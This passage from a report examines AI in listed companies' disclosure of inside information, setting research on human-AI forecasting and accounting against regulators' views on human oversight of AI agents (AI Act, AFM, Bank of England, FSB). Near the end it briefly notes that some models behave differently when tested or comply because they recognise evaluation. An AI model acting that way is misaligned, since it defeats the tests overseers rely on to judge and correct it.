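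Both explanations fit the fall in defaults, and a reminder would still be useful if it reduced them. The evidence is also limited because the researchers observed only two months of results and had not registered their analysis in advance, and because Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

The slider's effect on paperwork may matter as much as the reminder. Many suppliers needed the platform's credit report to approve a sale on credit, and moving the slider changed the report, so staff could overrule the model and still have the document their employer required. A disclosure committee's form could work the same way, with a field where the committee enters its own estimate of the price effect. That estimate would replace the system's in the final record, and the log should keep both.

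### Analysts against a model, and with one

Stock analysts' work is closer to a disclosure assessment, because they estimate what news about a company means for its share price. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" to predict share prices twelve months ahead. For each human forecast, the AI analyst used company, industry and economic data and the text of company disclosures available just before that forecast. The draft's sample has 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 analysts.

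In the version of the study published in 2024, the AI was more accurate than the analysts in 54.5 per cent of cases, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). The researchers had kept improving the model until they were confident that it beat the analysts overall, so its overall lead is partly a result of the design and is less informative than the kinds of cases in which each side did better. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information, while the analysts did better with companies whose value lay in things like research or a strong team, in industries where competition was changing fast, and when a company was in financial distress.

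Analysts may also bias their forecasts, for instance because of their employer's business interests. When the researchers corrected for predictable biases, the analysts' share of wins rose only from 45.5 to 46.5 per cent, about a fifth of the gap to an even split. In the 2022 draft, which had slightly different figures, the same correction closed 69 per cent of the gap. The AI's narrow lead remained after the revision, but predictable biases explained much less of it.

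The researchers then combined the analysts and the AI, and the combination beat the AI alone in 54.8 per cent of forecasts, according to Alpha Architect. It also avoided about 90 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 per cent of the AI's. The draft defines an extreme error as one larger than 90 per cent of analysts' errors on the same company in the previous three years.

In this combination, the researchers fed the analysts' forecasts into the model, and the model made the final prediction. People often cite these figures as evidence for augmented intelligence, but that means the reverse, a person making the judgement with AI support. The result supports asking the finance director for her own estimate and using it together with the system's, but it does not show that she would combine the two as well as the model did.

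Part of the study concerns analysts who could use AI themselves. Over several years, data firms began to sell information that software must process before anyone can use it, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. Cao and colleagues found that analysts covering the companies in the data then improved relative to the AI model, and that the improvement was concentrated at brokerages that had hired people with AI skills. Those brokerages may have invested in other things at the same time, so AI may not explain all of the improvement.

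*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), a newer study, is less encouraging. It examined reports from before and after the data provider FactSet added an AI platform. The comparison controls for lasting differences between analysts and for yearly changes at each broker and covered company. After the launch, reports by analysts with FactSet became more timely relative to those of other analysts, but their forecasts became less accurate. Abnormal trading volume also fell, which could mean investors found less in the reports to act on.

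FactSet did not assign its platform at random, so analysts with access may have changed their work in other ways too. But the pattern is plausible, and issuers have reason to worry about it because MAR requires announcements to be correct as well as quick. If an AI tool cuts the time needed to prepare a draft from three hours to one, the issuer could use some of the extra time for checking, or it could publish sooner. The analysts' results suggest that issuers will not automatically use the time for checking.

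### Accountants and uncertain outputs

Inside information often first appears as a number in a company's accounts. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants who use generative AI for the bookkeeping that produces such numbers, surveying 277 accountants and analysing task data from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that accountants with AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and spent 8.5 per cent less time on routine processing. Their records were also 12 per cent more detailed, because the software separated items such as bonuses and benefits that people had lumped together as payroll.

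If a listed company closed its books a week earlier, that would also change when its disclosure duties arise. The retailer's finance director, who sees in the third week of November that sales will fall, might see it in the second week instead, and the company would have to consider a profit warning then.

However, the firms had chosen to use AI, and a firm that buys new software may be well run or already improving. More detailed records are also not necessarily more accurate, since a system can put an expense into a specific but wrong category. Choi and Xie also registered an experiment, running from November 2024 to March 2025, that should help separate the effect of AI from the choice to adopt it.

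Senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence fell, whereas junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions. In Dell'Acqua's study, veteran recruiters gained less than others from a near-perfect tool, but the accountants' tool showed when its confidence was low, which gave experienced staff something to act on. An issuer that sends uncertain files for human review should therefore specify who reviews them. Otherwise, in a small finance department, the files can easily end up with the most junior person, who has the most time.

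### What investor relations teams use AI for

A 2024 survey by the consultancy EY and DIRK, the German investor relations association, found that two thirds of the companies surveyed used AI in financial communication. Poelzig and Dittrich, who cite the survey, say that companies then used AI mainly to translate and to analyse language and text.

Kovarova-Simecek, Koller and colleagues surveyed investor relations departments at 85 listed companies in November and December 2025 for *Gen-AI in IR 2.0*. Sixty per cent already used AI, up from 19 per cent in 2023, and another 29 per cent were testing it. The share using AI was higher in 2024, but the two surveys asked different companies, so the difference does not indicate a decline. The most common uses were translation and text drafting, which had previously been less common than translation.

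The survey also asked which kinds of work the departments used AI for. The first column shows what share of the 75 departments that answered used AI for each kind of work, and the second shows what share of 82 could imagine doing so in future.

| Work | Use AI now | Can imagine using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content for reports | 67% | 72% |
| Emails | 65% | 57% |
| Press releases and newsletters | 47% | 61% |
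| Finding suitable investors | 11% | 52% |
| Ad hoc announcements | 11% | 28% |

Only eight companies (11 per cent) used AI to draft ad hoc announcements, the German term for the publication of inside information, compared with 47 per cent for press releases. This gap suggests that departments see a difference between the two, even though the drafting is much the same. The reluctance may not last, since more than a quarter could imagine using AI for ad hoc announcements. The survey's list of uses did not include finding inside information or assessing its price effect, so the results cannot show whether companies have automated those steps. The survey also did not question legal departments, which usually assess the information.

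The answers are self-reported, and companies interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. Response rates ranged from 85 per cent in Austria to 12 per cent in Switzerland, so the results are most representative of Austrian companies.

Nearly three quarters of the departments had at most four people. In a team that small, the person who asks the AI system for a draft may also check it, and she is then checking a text that already says what she asked for. More than half of the departments (56 per cent) named excessive trust in AI results as a challenge, up from 38 per cent in 2023. Yet 31 per cent had offered no AI training in the previous two years, and of those that specified topics for future training, more chose text generation than law and compliance.

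Investors will not always know which texts AI helped to write. In the same survey, 37 per cent of departments would not tell investors about their use of AI, up from 10 per cent in 2023. Outsiders can only estimate this use from the texts. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) did this for company press releases distributed by Newswire, PRWeb and PRNewswire. It found that AI-assisted writing rose sharply from early 2023, and grew faster in releases on technical and business topics than in those about people and culture.

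Such services carry product launches and awards as well as price-sensitive news, so an estimate for all releases is a poor guide to announcements of inside information. The paper also suggests that AI's generic style could suit a company that wants to withhold sensitive details. A reviewer can easily miss such omissions, because a smooth sentence about "challenging conditions" contains nothing false. She has to notice that the draft left out the lost customer's name or the size of the order.

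### Boards that are still deciding

Forty-nine per cent of directors are actively reviewing which board decisions should remain human-led, according to *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, a World Economic Forum article by Jørgensen and Marlen Heide (2026). The figure comes from an index by Board Intelligence, where Jørgensen works. These directors may not have reached a decision, and the article gives no figure for how many mentioned disclosure.

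According to a July 2026 Deloitte publication cited in the same article, nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work, and most had no AI policy specifically for the board. Directors at such companies may already be pasting board papers into a chatbot, as employees do with the "shadow AI" that Manabat describes. Boards decide the largest matters, so their papers are among the company documents most likely to contain inside information.

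### How completely companies disclose without such tools

The FilingLoop test of AI agents had no human results for comparison. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough baseline for a related task, warning investors about a risk before it causes harm. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had harmed somebody, and 18,229 US securities filings by companies that had provided or used such systems. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare the companies' filings from before and after.

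They sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk and looked for matches. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or afterwards.

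| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after it | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before it | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither before nor after | 950 (50.0%) |

US companies must disclose only risks that are material to investors, and many incidents harmed the public without costing the company much, so the 50 per cent in the last row is not an error rate. Filings almost never covered harms to society such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues stress that these omissions need not break the law, but they want the law to require more disclosure.

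The 796 system failures, such as false output, crashes and security flaws, are a fairer baseline because they are more likely to cost the company money. In a third of these cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Size probably explains some of the omissions, because one failure at Amazon or Apple hardly matters to its investors. The matching was also loose, since a general sentence about AI risks could count as a warning.

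The share of system failures without any matching warning from the company fell from 61 per cent in 2016–19 to 19 per cent in 2024–26. But companies seldom made their warnings more specific after an incident. Of the 845 incidents with a warning both before and after, companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 378 cases and made changes that added nothing about the risk in another 368. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents, 27 of them in the filings they use for current events.

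An AI system that learned to draft from these filings would probably also issue a general warning and leave it unchanged. But AI could help match incidents to warnings. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to classify the incidents, and in a sample of 100 it agreed closely with a human coder. A company could use software to compare each new incident with its existing warnings, then have a person judge whether the difference is material. People presumably wrote or approved nearly all the filings, but some recent ones may include text drafted with AI, so a purely human baseline will be harder to obtain in future studies.

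### Results that came out too early

People and ordinary software also make mistakes at the last step, when information is released. On 28 April 2015, Twitter planned to publish its quarterly results after the stock market closed. The Nasdaq subsidiary that ran its investor relations website made them accessible too early. Selerity, a company that monitors such websites for financial data, found the figures and posted them on Twitter while the shares were still trading. The results were disappointing, and the shares ended the day about 18 per cent lower.

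On 26 November 2025, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster of the public finances, accidentally let outsiders open its forecast before the Chancellor had presented the Budget to Parliament. The OBR had uploaded the document in advance to a web address that was easy to guess from earlier ones, and the website's settings failed to block access. The OBR's chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. The OBR is not a listed company, but its forecasts can move the prices of government bonds.

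AI caused neither incident. Another reading of the text would not have prevented them, since the organisations meant to publish those contents. Somebody had to check who could open the file, including by testing access from outside the organisation. Software can repeat that test every minute until publication, which would be too tedious for a person. The check becomes more important if a company prepares announcements in advance. If Hybricon had prepared a text for each possible result of its bus tender, it would have had two files to protect for weeks. Anyone who found both would still not have known the result, but a file named "final" on the morning of the decision would have revealed it.

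## What financial supervisors accept as human oversight

Testing whether outsiders can open a file is also human oversight, even though it doesn't involve approving the text. Regulators disagree about how much oversight should work this way. Some stress that people must stay visibly involved in what an AI system does. Others doubt that approving individual outputs achieves much and would rather make somebody responsible for the whole process. Both groups were mostly thinking of banks and trading firms, so an issuer has to work out which of their arguments apply to it.

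### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out in some detail what a human overseer must be able to do. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

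1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that supply information or recommendations for a person's decision, as augmented intelligence does. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, which is modest given how often people in experiments followed wrong advice.

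Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to override an output but need not confirm each one, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where in most cases at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to neglect. For example, an investor relations assistant who can see that a draft is wrong but needs the finance director's permission to stop it lacks the necessary authority.

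Pressing the stop button on a trading system is usually safe, because the system places no more orders. But an issuer that stops its disclosure system still has a duty to publish, and may breach it by staying silent. The issuer therefore needs people who can find the facts, write the notice and send it without the system.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including education, recruitment and law enforcement. In finance, it includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals or price their life and health insurance. It does not include algorithmic trading or the use of AI to find inside information, assess it or decide whether to publish it.

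The high-risk category exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not market integrity. Article 14 therefore requires human oversight of a system that recommends refusing somebody a €2,000 loan, but not of one that recommends withholding a profit warning, even if the warning would take €200 million off the company's market value. The European Commission can extend the list of high-risk uses, but only within the eight areas and only to uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights to a similar degree, so it probably could not add disclosure decisions without new legislation.

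The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An issuer that uses AI in recruitment should check which date now applies to it. The date makes no difference to its disclosure system, but the five abilities are still a sensible checklist for anyone buying such a system.

### The AFM and visible oversight

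The Dutch markets supervisor, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), published a study of AI in trading in April 2026. Its announcement, *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), called for "visible human oversight and clear responsibilities". It leaves firms to decide where they use the technology, what limits apply and how they supervise possible interventions, so the call does not amount to a demand for human approval.

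The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) also describes oversight as a continuing check on models. People should validate that a model serves its intended purpose and does not process or spread distorted signals. Firms remain fully accountable for their systems, however complex. A trading firm could meet all of these expectations without anyone approving individual orders.

The AFM also proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", and that any agents it creates should inherit its regulatory status. The sponsor may be a natural or legal person, so it could be a company. The EU's rules on delayed disclosure are already stricter, because an issuer must record which people took the decision.

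The study's suggestions on records would be useful to an issuer. The AFM wants firms that trade with self-learning models to document every version, retraining, change of objective and human intervention. A supervisor can see from a log of interventions how often people changed what the system did, which a file of approvals doesn't show. An empty log could mean that the system made no mistakes that year or that nobody checked.

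Language models need particular care in compliance work because they can fill gaps in the data with plausible inventions. The AFM concludes that firms should not treat a model's output as evidence unless they can trace it to source data and a person has reviewed it. The AFM was writing about trading records, but its conclusion applies at least as strongly to an issuer's explanation for delaying disclosure. If a model writes that the company kept the talks confidential, someone should be able to verify this from the insider list and the access log.

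The study barely covers how issuers handle inside information. In an optimistic scenario set ten years in the future, companies disclose it "ultra rapidly" and human intervention in daily trading becomes less prominent. The AFM considers this scenario unrealistic, but presenting it as an ideal suggests that the supervisor does not consider human approval of each output essential.

The AFM says issuers must be able to substantiate their claims about AI, because exaggerated claims can mislead investors and breach MAR. By the same reasoning, a company that tells shareholders "our experts review every AI output" needs records to show that they do.

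### Doubts at the Bank of England

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in Portugal in June 2026 that the Bank's frameworks had not anticipated autonomous agents. In the speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that relying on a human in the loop for all the agents' actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.

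Her examples were trading and shopping, where an agent might refill a customer's fridge or book a holiday. If a hypothetical bank's customers sent a million agent payments a day and a person spent ten seconds checking each, the bank would need about 350 people working eight hours without a break, and few of them would still be attentive by the afternoon.

Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. The Bank had still defended existing regulation as flexible and focused on outcomes in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee. Breeden did not announce a rule, and her use of the word "all" leaves room for some human approval.

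Officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, went further in May 2026. According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They think that firms should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before they had the technology. For example, a general counsel who sent junior lawyers to search a data room was responsible for whom she sent, what she told them to look for and how she checked their work, even though she did not read every page herself.

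Practitioners have raised similar doubts in the AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets supervisor. Its members come from banks, insurers, technology companies and research. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members expected in February 2026 that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms moved agents from the back office to market-facing work. One member thought errors might become hard to detect, and that firms might then have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. Members also disagreed about what "human in the loop" should mean and whether one definition could serve several sectors.

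The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record the observation that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical in every context. Members suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates a crisis to see how its systems respond to unexpected inputs.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from regulated firms, at three meetings in late 2025, saw agentic AI as a challenge to keeping a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

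These discussions are good evidence of what the industry finds difficult, but weaker evidence of what protects the public. Many of the participants work for firms that would save money if fewer people had to approve outputs. The consortium's members give their own views, and the Bank warns against reading these as future policy. Neither the members nor Breeden cites a trial comparing approval of outputs with control of the process.

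### The Financial Stability Board's triggers

The FSB has tried to combine the two approaches. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) offers financial institutions a menu of 12 practices. The tenth is human oversight that fits the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. A bank would therefore apply different oversight to a tool that summarises meetings than to one that moves money.

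The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the draft distinguishes six models of oversight. In the most hands-on model, a person approves everything before it takes effect. The FSB's example is a bank whose AI agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, which analysts review before they go live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses at the bank fell by more than 20 per cent in a year, partly because of the system.

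The analysts approve rules for card payments rather than individual payments. One approval may govern millions of payments, so it is worth an hour of somebody's time. Similarly, an issuer might approve announcements in advance for each possible result of a tender.

The draft also describes this model's limits. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them. Real-time human monitoring becomes less practical as firms use more agents, and in some cases another AI agent may have to help monitor the steps. This saves labour, but a person still has to decide how far to trust the monitoring agent, which may have the same weaknesses as the agent it monitors.

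According to Reuters, the FSB's June draft included human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. In October 2026, within months of the reported doubts about the human in the loop, the FSB issued stricter final guidance. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB now wants more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The doubts and the guidance are compatible, because triggers reserve human approval for the actions that matter most, but the doubts are a reason to rely less on human oversight, while the guidance asks for more of it.

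The FSB also deleted a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", explaining that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is a useful warning to a general counsel who thinks of her system as a quick junior lawyer. She knows roughly which mistakes a junior lawyer makes and that a confused one will usually ask, but she cannot assume the same of an AI agent.

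Triggers for human review are harder to design for disclosure than for payments. A bank knows the amount of a payment before its agent sends it, so software can apply a threshold of €10,000 without judgement. An issuer can't use price sensitivity as a trigger in the same way, because the reviewer is there to judge whether a fact is price-sensitive. The issuer has to use something simpler that it can observe.

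The kitchen-appliance maker could require its system to alert the general counsel whenever a customer that accounts for more than a set share of group sales mentions ending a contract. The largest customer of its restaurant-oven division accounts for about 6 per cent, so a 5 per cent threshold would send her the customer's email, while a 10 per cent threshold would leave it in the sales mailbox. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and that choice may matter more than many of the later approvals.

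### What responsibility for the process consists of

"Responsibility for the process" can mean very little unless someone defines it. In its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorganChase listed controls it is adopting for AI agents, including clear human accountability, narrow access rights, continuous testing, escalation of riskier actions, circuit breakers and a human override. These controls and the consortium's suggestions can be grouped into five elements. The last column shows how they apply to an issuer.

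| Element | In a financial firm | In the appliance maker's disclosure work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named owner | One person answers for what the agent does | The general counsel answers for the search as well as the announcement |
| Testing | The firm tests the agent before and during use, including in simulated crises | Staff plant invented documents and rehearse a leak |
| Limits | The agent has only the access and powers its task requires | The system can read and draft but cannot publish |
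| Monitoring | Staff can trace each action to an agent and spot unusual patterns | Someone calls any division that has produced no alerts for three months |
| Power to stop | People can override the agent or switch it off | Staff can switch to a manual procedure within the hour |

The consortium discussed the execution boundary, a limit that separates the language model, whose output can vary, from ordinary software that follows fixed rules. For example, an issuer's model could propose any text, but the release program would send only a file that matched, character for character, the version the general counsel had approved, so changes the model made after approval could not reach the market.

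One of the consortium's working groups also proposed four steps for dealing with failures: identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it, collect the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and apply a control prepared in advance. Suppose the appliance maker's system fails to flag the large customer's email. The signal would be a fall in orders without a corresponding alert. The company would check the log to see whether the system had never opened the email or had opened it and classified it as harmless, because those failures need different repairs. Until the company fixed the system, a person would read all correspondence with its ten largest customers.

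This approach has its own weaknesses. It relies heavily on testing, and Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. The AFM similarly warns that a model may comply because it recognises that someone is evaluating it. Switching a system off can also do damage. Members of the consortium gave the example of a kill switch that stops a faulty system but also blocks payments.

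### Few decisions, many steps

There are far fewer disclosure decisions than card payments. If the appliance maker's committee considers 40 borderline matters a year and spends two hours on each, it needs 80 hours, which a company worth €2 billion can spare. Breeden's argument is about volume, so it gives an issuer little reason to take people out of the decision to publish or delay.

The search for inside information, by contrast, may involve hundreds of steps each day, as the system opens files, compares figures and discards what looks irrelevant. Suppose a search takes 300 steps and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. A general counsel who approves the two-page briefing at the end cannot see that the system discarded a relevant email at step 140. For this part of the work, the officials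 quoted by Risk.net seem to be right. Approving the output is inadequate however much time the reviewer has, and only testing and monitoring the search can help.

Their argument is less convincing for the decision itself. Responsibility for a process works well if the owner can find out how good the process is. A company can measure how many planted documents its search misses, but it has no comparable test of whether a system correctly judges that an early announcement would ruin a negotiation. All five elements could be in place and the system could still get that judgement wrong. As long as nobody can test the judgement, a person who examines the particular case adds a check that the process cannot.

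Speed is the best argument for applying Breeden's doubt to issuers. The AFM describes how, in April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 index of American shares swung from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent, before the White House denied the story. Consortium members expect AI agents to shorten reaction times further. If an issuer's secret deal leaks into such a market, an hour of deliberation may cost investors more than it used to.

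Even so, the company can leave the decision to people rather than a machine. Its committee can decide in advance what would count as a leak, approve a short statement for that case and name two people who may release it at any hour. The committee then does most of its deliberation before a leak, while there is still time. If the leak does not match the prepared statement, one of the two people has to correct the statement quickly, but this is still safer than writing a new one.

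### Whom these expectations bind

The FSB's practices do not address an appliance maker, because it is not a bank. They do not bind banks either, since the FSB presents them as options and leaves legal duties to national authorities. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors. The AFM points out that EU law on algorithmic trading already requires trading firms to test and monitor their algorithms, keep records and be able to reconstruct decisions. A listed bank is both an issuer and a supervised firm, so it has to consider the expectations for each.

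For other issuers, the supervisors' statements are mainly a source of ideas, though they could acquire some legal weight. A court deciding whether a company that published late was reasonably organised may look at what careful firms elsewhere were doing. Supervisors are also starting to ask listed companies about AI. GRC Report's *French Finance Embraces AI, but the AMF Warns Governance Must Catch Up* describes the French markets regulator's survey of 100 organisations, including listed companies and supervised firms. Ninety per cent used AI or planned to within a year.

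British issuers are already under a broader version of the organisational duty that ESMA decided not to propose. Under the FCA's listing principles, a listed company must take reasonable steps to establish and maintain adequate procedures, systems and controls for meeting its obligations. This duty covers how the company searches for inside information as well as how it decides on disclosure, so a company that bought a disclosure system and never tested it would struggle to show that it had complied, even if a director had signed every notice.

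In its long-standing guidance to issuers, the FCA also accepts that deciding whether information is inside information may be finely balanced, and it expects issuers to use their judgement with help from their advisers. Under the guidance, directors should carefully and continuously monitor whether a change in the company's circumstances requires an announcement. The FCA did not write the guidance with AI in mind, and it does not require a director to approve the text of each announcement. But a board can hardly claim to monitor continuously if it relies on a system's alerts and nobody checks what the system misses.

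Under the guidance, a short delay in disclosure may also be acceptable after an unexpected and significant event while the company clarifies the facts. If the news could leak in the meantime, the company should publish a holding announcement that gives as much detail as possible, explains why it cannot yet say more and promises an update. If it cannot or will not do so, it may be appropriate to suspend trading in its shares until it is ready. A suspension is about the closest equivalent in disclosure to the "safe state" in Article 14, but it prevents shareholders from selling that day.
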